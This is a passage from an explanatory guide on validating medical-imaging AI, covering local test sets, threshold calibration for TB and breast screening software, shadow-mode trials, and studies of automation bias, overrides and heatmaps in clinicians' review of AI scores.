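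Equipment can affect scores a good deal. In *Performance of CAD4TB artificial intelligence technology in TB screening programmes*, Nzimande, Murphy and colleagues (2025) looked for the threshold at which the CAD4TB software would catch 90% of tuberculosis cases on each of five X-ray systems. The thresholds ranged from 7 to 39 on a scale of 0 to 100. Some of that spread is probably chance, since the 39 came from only 17 people with tuberculosis. Testers can use a mismatch like this to identify which scanner to examine separately, but it is no reason to reject a product.

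After installing the software, the IT team should run the manufacturer's reference images through it. If the scores differ from the expected ones, the installation is at fault, and testing local patients' images is pointless until someone fixes it.

### How many cases a test needs

The local test set should contain images the developer has never had, from the kind of patients the software will score. Radiologists and the physicist usually assemble it from the hospital's archive, ideally with a statistician's help. Taking consecutive patients is safer than choosing them, because people tend to choose clear or memorable cases. The testers also need a reference standard for each image.

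The size of the set depends on how precise the answer has to be. To estimate a sensitivity of about 90% to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, the number of diseased cases is

n = 1.96² × 0.90 × 0.10 / 0.05² ≈ 138.3

or 139 after rounding up. Healthy people don't count toward this number. If screening finds 6 cancers per 1,000 mammograms, 139 cancers require 139 / 0.006, or about 23,000 examinations. A site that screens 10,000 women a year would need more than two years of them, plus follow-up for the cancers that surface between screening rounds. Specificity is much easier to measure. With 23,000 examinations, the margin of error on a specificity of 90% is only 0.4 points.

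*Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, WHO's toolkit for tuberculosis programs, uses the same formula and rounds the result to 138 cases. To find that many, a program has to test 6,900 people if 2% of the population has tuberculosis, and 27,600 if 0.5% does. At the $13 per laboratory test that WHO assumes, the tests alone would cost about $359,000 for the larger group.

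### Enriched test sets and their bias

Testers usually reduce the number of people needed by using an enriched test set, for which they select ill and healthy people separately so that the ill make up a much larger share than in real life. With 138 of each, the tuberculosis study needs only 276 people. Sensitivity and specificity measured this way can still be valid, but the testers have to recalculate positive predictive value from the real prevalence. At 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, positive predictive value is 90% when half the people are ill but under 16% when 2% are.

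The choice of ill people for a test can bias the measured sensitivity. Patients already diagnosed at a clinic are the easiest to include, but they tend to have symptoms and more advanced disease than people found by screening. In *Clinical evaluation of computer-aided digital x-ray detection of pulmonary tuberculosis*, Scott, Perumal and colleagues (2025) tested software in South African communities. Its area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen ill person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, was 0.85 among people with symptoms and 0.79 among those without. Testing only clinic patients would have overstated the software's ability to find disease without symptoms.

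Specificity comes out too high if the healthy group consists of volunteers with perfect lungs, and too low if it consists of people whose X-rays had already worried a doctor. Codlin and colleagues' test library has the second problem. A screening project in Ho Chi Minh City X-rayed 30,135 people, but only 3,231 had a laboratory test, mostly because a radiologist had found their X-rays suspicious. Codlin and colleagues warn that their library can't be used to choose a threshold for a real program. It also contains few of the cases that the radiologists overlooked, so it is a weak test of whether the software can find them.

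Even a very large study can't measure the software's sensitivity directly if low scorers never have the laboratory test. *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds* (Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues, 2025) reports on the screening of 52,835 people in Uganda, 382 of whom had positive sputum tests. The researchers didn't ask for sputum from the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 on a scale of 0 to 1. If 0.1% of those people had tuberculosis, the software missed about 44 cases and its sensitivity at a threshold of 0.1 was about 90%. At a rate of 0.3%, it missed about 132 cases and its sensitivity was about 75%. Sung and colleagues consider the lower rate more likely, based on another Ugandan study that tested everyone. A screening program could estimate its own rate by testing a random sample of its low scorers.

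These choices account for part of the disagreement between published figures. At a sensitivity of about 90%, specificity was 45% in Scott and colleagues' study, 46% for the older of Codlin and colleagues' two versions, 65% for the newer of Nzimande and colleagues' two, and 84% in Uganda. The products and populations differ, and so do the groups without the disease, which are used to calculate specificity. Sung and colleagues counted everyone who came for screening, most of whom had clear lungs, whereas Scott and colleagues drew on people who already had symptoms, risk factors or an abnormal X-ray. *Bridging the analog divide* cites WHO's updated target for a screening test as at least 90% sensitivity and at least 80% specificity. Whether a program meets that target therefore depends partly on who is included in the test.

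A breast screening site could build a reasonable enriched test set from all its known cancers over several years, including those diagnosed between screening rounds, and a random sample of healthy women from the same years and machines. If the cancers came from one machine and the healthy women from another, a program could appear to detect cancer when it was only distinguishing between the machines.

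### Pass criteria

Before anyone sees a result, the clinicians, physicist and administrators should agree on what counts as a pass. Mahmood and colleagues recommend a written manual that lists each test, how to measure the result, and the acceptable range. Without one, people tend to find reasons to accept a disappointing result, especially if the hospital has already paid for the system.

The criterion has to allow for chance. If the hospital requires the software to catch at least 90% of 139 cases, a program whose true sensitivity is exactly 90% will fail about half the time. It makes more sense to choose the lowest acceptable sensitivity, say 80%, and require the whole 95% confidence interval to lie above it. The software would then have to catch at least 121 of the 139 cases. A program with a true sensitivity of 90% would pass about nine times in ten, and one with 80% only about one time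 in forty.

Some criteria should be practical, such as the largest acceptable share of examinations that come back without a score or the number of extra recalls the clinic can handle in a week.

### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, the software runs on live cases while its output stays hidden from the treating clinicians. The IT team sets this up, and a radiologist who isn't reporting those cases compares the scores with the reports and later with the patients' outcomes. Mahmood and colleagues suggest running such a trial after installation and before clinical use. They also suggest it for hospitals that have no stored test set.

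Testing on live cases reveals problems that don't show up in a tidy archive, such as images that never reach the software, a view it can't process, or a scanner that labels its files differently. It also shows how many patients the software would flag. After 5,000 mammograms, the hospital would know a flag rate of 10% to within about 0.8 points. But those mammograms would contain only about 30 cancers, so an estimated sensitivity of 90% could be off by 11 points either way. A hospital that stops after a few weeks without problems has tested the software's connections and the workload, but has learned little about how often the software misses disease.

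Hiding the scores raises an ethical problem when a score is high and the scan has been reported as normal. Mahmood and colleagues ask for a procedure to deal with harmful recommendations, but patients can also be harmed when nobody acts on a correct score. For urgent conditions, the radiologist who compares scores with reports should review such cases the same day and have the authority to call the treating doctor.

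Staff training can start during this period. Mahmood and colleagues suggest that users watch the software work on real cases, so they can see its failures before they rely on it. They can use cases that have already been reported, so that the software doesn't influence live readings.

### Subgroups, disagreements and the decision

A good overall result can hide a bad one in a particular group, so the physicist or statistician should break the results down by age, sex, scanner and any illness likely to change the image. In Scott and colleagues' study, the AUC was 0.85 for people without HIV and 0.76 for people with it. In Nzimande and colleagues' study, it was 0.89 for people who had never had tuberculosis and 0.76 for those who had had it before. Scars from old tuberculosis look like new disease, so people who have recovered can get high scores.

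Subgroup results are often too imprecise to rely on. If 28 of the 139 cases belong to one group, a sensitivity of 90% has a margin of error of 11 percentage points. To measure each group as precisely as the whole, the hospital needs 139 cases from each. Comparing many groups can also turn up differences that are due to chance. In Nzimande and colleagues' data, one X-ray system seemed to give significantly better results than another, but the difference was no longer significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. The hospital should choose a few subgroups in advance and treat an unexpected result in any other as a reason to collect more cases.

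Senior radiologists then review the cases in which the software and the reference standard disagree, preferably without knowing which answer came from the software. They should look for causes the errors share, such as implants, movement or poor positioning. Reviewers often explain each error separately and fail to notice that many came from the same scanner. If the reference standard is a human reading, they also need to review a random sample of cases in which the two agreed, because both may have made the same mistake.

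Finally, the group compares the results with the criteria and accepts the system, restricts it to certain patients or scanners, or rejects it. The record of this decision should include the system version, the threshold, the make-up of the test set, the results for each subgroup and the name of whoever approved it. This record is the baseline for all later checks, and the hospital should keep the test images so that it can run them again. The most likely failure at this stage is that the system passes from trial to routine use without anyone making a decision.

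Someone also has to confirm that the software is using the chosen threshold. According to the Stop TB Partnership, which publishes a guide to tuberculosis software, only the manufacturer can change this setting. Running a few test images that score just above and just below the chosen threshold will show whether the manufacturer has set it correctly.

### The threshold as a clinical choice

Suppose a program screens 10,000 people, of whom 200 are ill. At one threshold its sensitivity and specificity are both 90%, so it finds 180 of the ill and raises 980 false alarms. At a higher threshold its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity 95%, so it finds 160 and raises 490 false alarms. At the lower threshold, the program finds 20 more patients but also raises 490 more false alarms, or about 25 for each extra patient.

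Accuracy measurements can't show whether that trade-off is a good one. In tuberculosis screening, a false alarm usually means an unnecessary sputum test, while a missed patient may infect others, so 25 false alarms may be acceptable. In breast screening, a false alarm means a recall, weeks of worry and sometimes a biopsy. The disease is also rarer in breast screening. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, the same change in threshold would find 6 more cancers and raise 497 more false alarms, or about 83 for each extra cancer found.

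The trade-off can be written as a rule. Suppose missing a patient does B times as much harm as a false alarm, and people with a certain score have a probability p of being ill. The program should flag them if

p × B > 1 − p

If one missed patient is as bad as 49 false alarms, everyone whose chance of disease exceeds 2% should have the follow-up test. Sung and colleagues used the same cut-off, which corresponds to 50 laboratory tests for each positive result. The chance of disease has to come from local data, because the score isn't a probability. In Uganda, only 24% of the people who scored 0.9 or more tested positive.

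The rule can give different thresholds for different people. In Uganda, the score at which 2% of people tested positive was 0.47 for men under 40 and 0.89 for women of 40 and over. Older people have more lung abnormalities from causes other than tuberculosis, and women there had less of the disease. Separate thresholds raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, without causing more false alarms.

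Statistical software often suggests the threshold with the highest Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. The index gives a percentage point of sensitivity the same weight as a percentage point of specificity. In the example of 10,000 people, a point of sensitivity is 2 patients and a point of specificity is 98 healthy people, so the index treats one missed patient as being as bad as 49 false alarms. In breast screening, the figure would be about 166. Few hospitals that use the index have probably chosen this weighting deliberately.

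The cost per case found is also a poor guide for choosing a threshold. WHO's toolkit uses the example of a hypothetical prison screening program in which about 3,000 people have tuberculosis. At a threshold of 10 out of 100, the program misses 14 of them and spends $614 on tests per case found. At a threshold of 99, it spends only $327 per case but misses 93% of the people with tuberculosis. The relevant cost is that of each additional case found as the threshold is lowered step by step.

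Capacity also limits the choice of threshold. If a laboratory can process 30 samples a day and the program sends 40, results come back late and some patients may be impossible to find again, so a lower threshold can lead to fewer people being treated. The choice also depends on whether a missed patient will have another chance to be identified, such as a second reader or another screening round. A manufacturer's default setting doesn't account for these local facts, so the clinicians who handle the follow-up and the managers who pay for it should choose the threshold together, ideally with patients.

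### Tuberculosis software in place of a human reader

WHO recommends that software "may be used in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over in groups for which WHO advises tuberculosis screening. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rates the certainty of the evidence as low. It dates from 2021, and WHO (2025) kept it unchanged.

The evidence came from three independent evaluations of three programs. WHO's experts compared each program's specificity, at the threshold where it detected 90% of laboratory-confirmed cases, with that of human readers in the same studies. Specificity varied widely from place to place for both the software and the readers, and the ranges overlapped so much that the experts saw little difference between the two. They also noted that in many countries general practitioners with no training in radiology read the X-rays, so the studies may have understated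 what the software adds. The software's main drawback was that it could not detect other lung diseases, which a human reader might notice.

In June 2025 WHO approved six products, after the Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics in Geneva had tested them on a separate set of images. EATG's *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025) reproduces the announcement, which stresses that people who screen positive need a confirmatory test before treatment. This laboratory test catches false positives, but no comparable check catches false negatives, because a person might never look at an X-ray that scores below the threshold. WHO's toolkit describes one arrangement in which a human reader checks 10% of the images that the software passed as normal.

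WHO calls local calibration essential because the accuracy of the same software at the same threshold had varied substantially between settings. Its procedure is for countries that have already decided to use the software and need only a threshold. The screening program first defines who it will screen and where, since one threshold may not suit both a city hospital and a village survey. It then recruits consecutive people from that population, or assembles an enriched set if suitable records exist. Everyone has an X-ray and a laboratory test for tuberculosis, whatever score the software gives. The team enters the scores and test results into an online tool, along with the population size, the prevalence of tuberculosis and the cost of a test. For each possible threshold, the tool calculates the cases found and missed, the false alarms and the cost. The team uses these results to choose a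 threshold.

Many programs can't afford such a study. *Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a cheaper method that Médecins Sans Frontières used in Tondo, a crowded district of Manila. Before the software arrived, radiologists there sent 35% of people for a sputum test. The team ran the software on 641 stored X-rays and found that a threshold of 27 would refer the same share. To be cautious, the team started slightly lower, at 25.

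The laboratory could take 30 samples a day from a site that screened up to 87 people, which also works out at about 35%. In the first two weeks the software referred 37.5%, so the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later it looked at the results by score and found that only 7 of the 473 people who scored from 28 to 31 had tested positive. It then raised the threshold to 32. Staff had at first resisted any loss of sensitivity, and these figures helped persuade them. The results up to that point show how the price of an additional case rises as the threshold falls:

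| Threshold | Laboratory tests | Cases found | Extra tests per extra case, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 639 | 252 | – |
| 50 | 854 | 291 | 6 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 17 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 30 |
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 57 |

Carnimeo and colleagues give 60 as the manufacturer's recommended threshold. It would have missed 88 of the 340 cases. Lowering it to 50 would have found 39 of those, with only six more tests for each case found. The team set the threshold at 32. Going down to 28 would have found seven more cases but required 402 more tests, so the team was in effect unwilling to do 57 tests to find one more patient.

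People who scored below the threshold had a sputum test only if they reported symptoms, so nobody knows how many cases without symptoms there were among them. The Manila figures can therefore show how many cases would be missed by raising the threshold from 28, but not how many more might be found by lowering it.

### Why a threshold does not carry over

Codlin and colleagues ran two versions of one product, Lunit INSIGHT CXR, on the same 2,708 X-rays from Ho Chi Minh City. At a threshold of 0.217, the older version caught 90% of the cases with a specificity of 46%. The newer version gave higher scores to both ill and healthy people, so at the same threshold it caught 96% of the cases, but its specificity fell to 23%. A program that installed the update without changing the threshold would have needed 36% more laboratory tests to find 7% more cases. After Codlin and colleagues raised the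 threshold to 0.480, the two versions performed about equally well.

By contrast, scores fell between versions of CAD4TB, the product used in Manila. In Nzimande and colleagues' study of 6,524 people in South Africa and Lesotho, version 6 caught 90% of cases at a threshold of 52, while version 7 needed a threshold of 21 to catch the same share. Version 7 was the better program, with a specificity of 65% compared with 55% for version 6. But a clinic that upgraded and kept the threshold at 52 would have missed many more patients. It would also have made fewer referrals, which might have looked like an improvement.

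Even the same version can need different thresholds in different populations. Scott and colleagues also tested version 7 of CAD4TB in South Africa, where it detected 90% of cases only at a threshold of 5. Their participants came from community screening, whereas nearly half of the tuberculosis patients in Nzimande and colleagues' study had come to a clinic with symptoms and so probably had more visible disease. At a threshold of 10, the software detected only 85% of cases in the community. A community program that used the threshold of 21 would have missed more than 15% of its cases, and one that used the developer's setting, which Scott and colleagues give as 50, would have missed even more.

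## Checking a single score, and how often clinicians catch a wrong one

A hospital that has tested its software and set a threshold knows roughly how often the scores will be wrong, but not for which patients. The clinician who reports the image has to find those patients, and may have only a minute or two to do it. It helps to check in a fixed order, starting with faults that make a score meaningless and ending with doubts about its exact value.

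1. Confirm that the score belongs to this patient, this date and this side of the body, and that the software can handle the view. Gurabi, Hosseini-Begtary and colleagues (2026), in *The AI implementation gap in trauma radiography*, studied a fracture program that can't analyze the skull, face or neck, so the lack of a flag on such an X-ray means nothing.
2. Judge the image. Movement, a rotated hand, poor exposure or a joint cut off at the edge can distort a score, and the patient may need a new image rather than a new score.
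3. Look at what the software measured. If it marks joints, lung zones or lesions, compare the marks with the anatomy. If it gives only a total, this check is impossible.
4. Compare the score with earlier images and the clinical facts. A joint damage total that drops by 20 points in a year needs an explanation, and so does a nearly normal lung score in a patient who is short of oxygen.
5. Accept the score, override it or refer the image to a colleague, and record the reason.

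The treatment decision needs its own check. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes a simulation in which residents (doctors training in a specialty) saw false estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they had rated the image correctly, they still changed the patient's management to fit the false estimate.

None of the experiments described below tested this whole sequence. It follows from the ways in which scorers are known to fail.

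### Errors a clinician can see, and errors they can't

Clinicians can recognize the cause of some errors on the image. The software may have labeled the ring finger as the middle finger, or graded the edge of a metal implant as bone. In Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025), *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, the software falsely flagged aneurysms (bulges in the brain's arteries) on ten scans. All ten false alarms had a harmless anatomical explanation, most often a loop in a vessel.

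Even visible errors differ in how easy they are to catch. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), four radiologists reviewed mammograms that software or another radiologist had already marked. They removed 63% of the software's false marks on large benign calcifications, which have a typical appearance, and 46% of those on small calcifications. They removed only 21% of its false marks on benign masses, which can look much like cancer.

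A clinician cannot tell when a score is only slightly wrong. *Upskilling or deskilling?* (Savardi, Signoroni and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brixia score, which grades COVID-19 pneumonia on a chest X-ray from 0 to 18. Five experienced radiologists differed from their own consensus by an average of about 1.7 points. A one-point error by the software is therefore smaller than a typical expert's, and a radiologist who changes a 7 to an 8 is as likely to add an error as to remove one.

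Findings that the software misses are also hard to catch, because there is no mark to examine. The clinician can find them only by reading the whole image as if there were no software.

### When an override helps

Suppose there are two possible answers, the machine is right 95% of the time and the clinician 85%, and their errors are independent. They disagree when exactly one of them is wrong:

0.95 × 0.15 + 0.05 × 0.85 = 0.1425 + 0.0425 = 0.185

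The clinician and the machine therefore disagree in 18.5% of cases, and the machine is right in 77% of those (0.1425 / 0.185). If the clinician overrides the machine whenever they disagree, accuracy falls to the clinician's own 85%. Accuracy stays at 95% if the clinician never overrides, but then the review doesn't improve on the machine alone.

To improve on the machine's 95% accuracy, the clinician needs a reason for overriding it that is much more common when the machine is wrong. In 10,000 cases, the two disagree on 1,850, and the machine is right in 1,425 of these and wrong in 425. Suppose an implant is present in 40% of the cases where the machine is wrong and 5% of those where it is right. If the clinician overrides only when there is an implant, they correct 170 errors and introduce about 71, which raises accuracy to 96%. The reason has to be at least 3.4 times as common among the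 machine's errors as among its correct answers (1,425 / 425). "It looks more like a 3 to me" isn't enough, because the clinician's 85% accuracy already reflects their general impression.

When the machine and the clinician agree, they are right 99% of the time, but only if their errors are independent. If both are instead wrong in 3% of cases because the same films mislead them, they disagree in only 14% of cases, and the machine is right in 86% of those. Shared errors therefore make a clinician who overrides the machine more likely to be wrong, and they make agreement weaker evidence that the score is correct.

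When a disease is rare, it also matters whether the machine or the clinician flagged the image. Suppose 6 women in 1,000 have cancer, the machine's sensitivity and specificity are both 95%, and the clinician's are both 85%. A woman flagged only by the machine has a 2% chance of cancer, and one flagged only by the clinician has about a 0.2% chance. If one missed cancer is as bad as 49 false alarms, the threshold for a recall is 2%, so the first woman is right at it and the second is well below it. But the 0.2% is an average over everything the clinician might find suspicious, and a mass that wasn't there two years ago is a much better reason for a recall than a vague unease.

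In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions*, Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues (2023) gave 92 radiologists suggested ratings for mammograms, only 73% of which were correct. Even so, when the radiologists departed from a suggestion, their own rating was wrong 70% of the time.

### How often readers follow a wrong suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it. The best-known experiment on it in radiology is *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), in which Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms. The radiologists used BI-RADS, a standard scale of suspicion on which the higher categories usually lead to a biopsy. They saw a suggested rating for each mammogram and believed it came from an AI system, but the researchers had chosen it. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build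 trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

| Readers | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Every mammogram came with a suggestion, so we don't know how well the same people would have rated those 12 mammograms alone. But difficult images are unlikely to explain such large drops in accuracy. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues found a similar drop, from 78% correct after a right suggestion to 28% after a wrong one. Radiologists deferred less in other experiments. In a Milan study mentioned in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, they followed deliberately wrong advice in about a third of cases.

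Experience protected readers more in Kim and colleagues' aneurysm study. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without commercial software, at least four weeks apart. The software wrongly flagged some spots as aneurysms. The three least experienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of 30 readings of these spots without the software, but in only 7 of 30 with it. They also recommended a follow-up MRI 21 times with the software, compared with 9 times without it. The three very experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 readings both times.

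Three readers are too few to prove that specialists are immune, and the five very experienced radiologists in the mammography experiment clearly weren't. The kind of error may explain part of the difference. A neuroradiologist can recognize a vessel loop and dismiss the flag, but nothing on a mammogram shows that a suggested 4 should have been a 3. With the aneurysm software, the beginners' sensitivity rose from 69% to 100%, but their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The scans tested how readers respond to false alarms, so the study provides little evidence about aneurysms that the software misses.

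Missed disease may be the greater danger. Taib, Partridge and colleagues, in *Automation bias in action*, tracked the eyes of ten readers from Britain's NHS Breast Screening Programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. The readers examined mammograms unaided and then, six weeks later, with commercial software. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports the results for 60 cases, including 14 cancers that the software had missed. The readers' median sensitivity for those 14 cancers fell from 71% unaided to 39% with the software. They also made slightly fewer fixations on these images, 0.44 a second instead of 0.47.

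False flags in the same experiment did not cause similar harm. On the 14 healthy women whom the software wrongly flagged, specificity rose from 21% to 39%. Readers may have been reassured by low scores instead of simply obeying the flags. The software scored each flag from 0 to 100 and displayed every flag that scored 10 or more. In one normal mammogram, the highest score was 35. Six of the ten readers marked something suspicious there when they worked alone, but only two did so with the software. Because everyone read unaided first, some of the change could also be due to practice.

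Software can also help radiologists look in the right places. RSNA's *AI Spots More Lesions on Mammograms* reports on 12 radiologists who read 150 mammograms, half from women with cancer. With software, they detected cancer more accurately overall and spent more time on areas that contained lesions.

Two studies tested people who had to commit to an answer before seeing the machine's. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* (Rainey, Bond and colleagues, 2025) tested 54 student and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take X-rays. Each judged three of 21 arm and hand examinations, first alone and then with feedback from software that was right on 12 of the 21. When the software was wrong, the students' accuracy fell from 59% to 49% and the qualified radiographers' from 69% to 64%. When it was right, accuracy rose by 13 to 15 points in both groups. Students said the software's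 diagnosis changed their minds in 33% of cases, and qualified radiographers said it did in 19%. Many participants used a phone, which probably lowered accuracy in both groups.

In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence* by Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), ten residents each rated 223 breasts. Four weeks later they saw their first ratings together with the software's output, and they changed 216 of the 2,230 ratings. Of these changes, 61% moved closer to the consensus of two experts and 37% moved further away. Asked why they had changed their ratings, the residents said that in 79 cases the software's output showed something they had overlooked, and that in 70 cases they trusted it more than their own judgment. The reasons for the remaining 67 changes were different or unclear.

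Only the first of those reasons can be checked on the image. Trust in the software accounted for far more of the changes in confidence. The residents gave it as the reason in 83% of the 325 readings where they kept their rating but changed how sure they were. The share of readings made with high confidence rose from 70% to 81%, while exact agreement with the experts rose only from 46.6% to 47.6%, so a clinician who feels surer after seeing a matching score isn't necessarily right more often. No comparison group reread the images without software, so a second look may have produced some of the added confidence.

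### Eight residents and a severity score for COVID-19

The mammography experiments used a short scale and mostly artificial suggestions. Savardi and colleagues tested working software on a graded score, which is closer to the task of overseeing automated scoring.

During the first wave of the pandemic, radiologists at the Spedali Civili hospital in Brescia, Italy, began scoring the chest X-rays of COVID-19 patients with the Brixia system, which divides the lungs into six zones and grades each from 0 to 3, for a maximum of 18. About 50 radiologists scored about 5,000 X-rays in a month, and developers used these to train a program called BS-Net. On a separate set of X-rays that five radiologists had scored by consensus, BS-Net came closer to the consensus than the average radiologist did. The residents in the trial were therefore supervising software that probably scored X-rays better than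 they did.

Four of the eight residents were in their first year of training and four were in their third. They scored 150 X-rays from the consensus set, 50 under each of three conditions. They had no software in the first condition, could call up its output with a click in the second, and saw the output alongside the X-ray in the third. The output was a grade for each zone, a confidence value for each grade, and a colored map of the areas that had influenced the software. All the residents had seen examples of the output before they started.

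When the software was optional, the residents consulted it in 70% of cases, more often for mild and moderate disease than for the most severe. The ICC among the eight rose from 0.665 without software to 0.788 with optional software and 0.813 when its output was always visible.

The residents' average error against the consensus also fell significantly in both software conditions. Higher agreement alone would be weak evidence that they scored more accurately, because eight people who copied the same wrong score would agree perfectly. Each condition used different X-rays, but easier images are unlikely to explain the improvement, because the expert radiologists' errors were slightly larger on the two sets that the residents scored with software. The third set also had a slightly wider spread of severity than the first, which raises an ICC, but with their unaided error the residents would have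 reached an ICC of only about 0.69 on it.

Savardi and colleagues then looked at the X-rays on which the software was wrong. Five experts had agreed that a total within 2 points of the consensus was acceptable, partly because of how doctors used the score to judge a patient's prognosis. When the software's error was between about 2 and 3 points, the residents' error grew almost one for one with it. Above 3 points, the third-year residents' error stayed nearly level as the software's grew, and the first-year residents' error fell. Over this range, the residents were off by an average of 2.88 points when the software was optional and 2.75 when its output was always visible.

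Savardi and colleagues describe this as resilience to the software's errors. The residents did stop following the software when it was badly wrong, and it may have helped that some of the causes were visible. Air around the lungs, fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart can cause scoring errors, and a resident can recognize all three. But an average error of 2.75 points is still outside the limit the experts had set. The residents reduced the large errors but did not fully correct them, and they seem to have passed on most of the errors between 2 and 3 points.

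A simpler possible explanation for the level part of the curve is that the residents ignored the software on those X-rays and scored for themselves. Their error would then no longer depend on the software's, and 2.8 points may be their usual error when scoring difficult films alone. The trial can't test this, because nobody scored the same X-rays with and without software. This part of the curve is also probably based on a small number of images, since accurate software makes few large errors in 100 X-rays.

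In this trial, the smallest error a clinician could be expected to catch in a desk check was about 3 points on an 18-point scale, or one grade in each of three zones. In a hospital, smaller errors will usually get through, even when they are large enough to matter.

### The machine alone and the machine with a clinician

If clinicians accept some wrong scores and reject some right ones, a good program may do better without them. Twilt, Saha and colleagues (2025) examined this in *AI-Assisted vs Unassisted Identification of Prostate Cancer in Magnetic Resonance Images*, with 61 readers from 17 countries and MRI scans of 360 men, 122 of whom had significant prostate cancer. The reference standard was biopsy, surgery or at least three years of follow-up, so the software got no credit for merely matching radiologists' readings. Readers assessed each scan with and without the software, in sessions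 four weeks apart.

The AUC was 0.882 for the readers alone, 0.916 for the readers with software and 0.947 for the software alone. Seeing the software's output closed about half of the gap between the readers and the software. It raised the AUC by 0.053 for less experienced readers and by 0.018 for experts. The software's advantage might not hold elsewhere, because it combined the five best programs from an international competition, and most of the scans came from hospitals that had supplied its training data.

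Fracture detection shows a similar pattern with smaller differences. *Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* pools studies of CT scans and gives a sensitivity of 89% for software alone, 88% for readers with software and 83% for readers without it. Specificity was almost the same for all three, and only three studies tested readers with software. The review *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* finds that software alone doesn't consistently beat experienced radiologists on radiographs. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* (2026) rates the evidence on software alone as weak and the evidence that software improves readers' performance as moderate. Readers probably do better with software than without it. Whether software alone would do better than readers using it depends on the task and the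 product.

Gurabi and colleagues studied routine practice at an emergency department in Budapest. In February 2024, radiologists there could consult fracture-detection software if they wished. The software alone found 93.5% of 567 fractures, and the radiologists reported 90.0%. Three months earlier, without the software, the radiologists had found 89%, so access to it made almost no difference to their sensitivity.

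The published counts are detailed enough to reconstruct every disagreement in those two weeks:

| Who reported a fracture | There was a fracture | There was none |
|---|---|---|
| Only the software | 57 | 31 |
| Only the radiologist | 37 | 19 |

The software and the radiologist disagreed in 144 of 1,143 cases. The software was right in 76 of these (53%), which were 57 fractures that only it found and 19 false alarms that only the radiologist raised. The two were so evenly matched that always trusting either one would be a poor rule. But in the disputed cases, whichever one reported a fracture was right about two times in three, and between them they found all 567 fractures. If a second radiologist had looked at the disputed cases, about one in eight of the total, the department could have caught up to 57 more fractures. This is the argument for letting clinicians refer a case, as well as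 accept or override the software's reading. These figures may slightly overstate how well the two do together, since one musculoskeletal radiologist decided what counted as a fracture and could have overlooked some too.

The radiologists may never have looked at some of those 57 flags, because they chose when to use the software. In Sossavi and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the second readers had the marks in front of them. They dismissed only 13 of the 316 cancers that a first reader, human or machine, had marked correctly, and the software had marked all 13. They also removed 193 of 394 false alarms and found 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed. The readers dismissed correct marks much less often than they failed to add a missed cancer (13 cases against 32).

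### Explanations and heatmaps

Developers often try to help clinicians catch errors by showing how the software reached its answer. They usually do this with a heatmap, which colors the parts of the image that most influenced the result.

In a study by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, some radiologists saw only the suggested rating, some could also open a heatmap, and some had both a heatmap and a chart of features such as a lesion's shape and margin. The three groups made about the same number of errors. Radiologists opened the heatmap in 83% of the cases where it was available, but looked at the chart for more than two seconds in only 9%. Other groups watched videos about the strengths or weaknesses of AI beforehand, but these made no significant difference either.

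In Rainey and colleagues' study, participants' accuracy on examinations that showed an injury or disease fell from about 66% to 58% after they saw the software's heatmap, then rose to 72% once they saw its diagnosis. The software was often wrong, so its heatmaps may have drawn attention away from the injury or disease.

The review *Augmentation or erosion?* offers a reason for such results. Most explanations of this kind are approximations that a separate method computes after the prediction, and two methods can explain the same prediction differently. A convincing picture can therefore increase trust without helping anyone tell a correct prediction from a wrong one.

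A heatmap still has a limited use in checking a score. If the color lies over an implant or outside the lung, the software has probably measured the wrong thing. But color over the correct joint doesn't show whether the erosion deserves a 2 or a 3. Only one of the eight residents in Brescia paid the most attention to the heatmap, while most looked at the grades and confidence values.

### Reading before seeing the score

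When clinicians record an opinion before seeing the software's score, their opinion is independent of it, as the override calculation assumes, and they can't overlook a disagreement. The residents in Brescia said they would prefer to see the software's score after forming their own.

The evidence that reading an image before seeing the software's output reduces errors is mostly indirect. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues cite earlier research on computer-aided detection, an older kind of software, in which a poor program did significant harm when readers saw its marks while they read. Rainey and colleagues' participants answered first, and wrong feedback lowered their accuracy by about 5 percentage points overall, far less than in the mammography experiments. But the tasks, readers and software all differed, so the order of reading may not explain the smaller drop.

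Reading the image before seeing the software's findings takes away some of the time that software saves. Kim and colleagues told their readers to look at the software's findings first, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. A clinician who has already committed to an answer may also defend it when the software's flag is correct. It makes sense for a site with limited time to have clinicians read first where a wrong score would do the most harm, and to decide in advance which disagreements go to a colleague.

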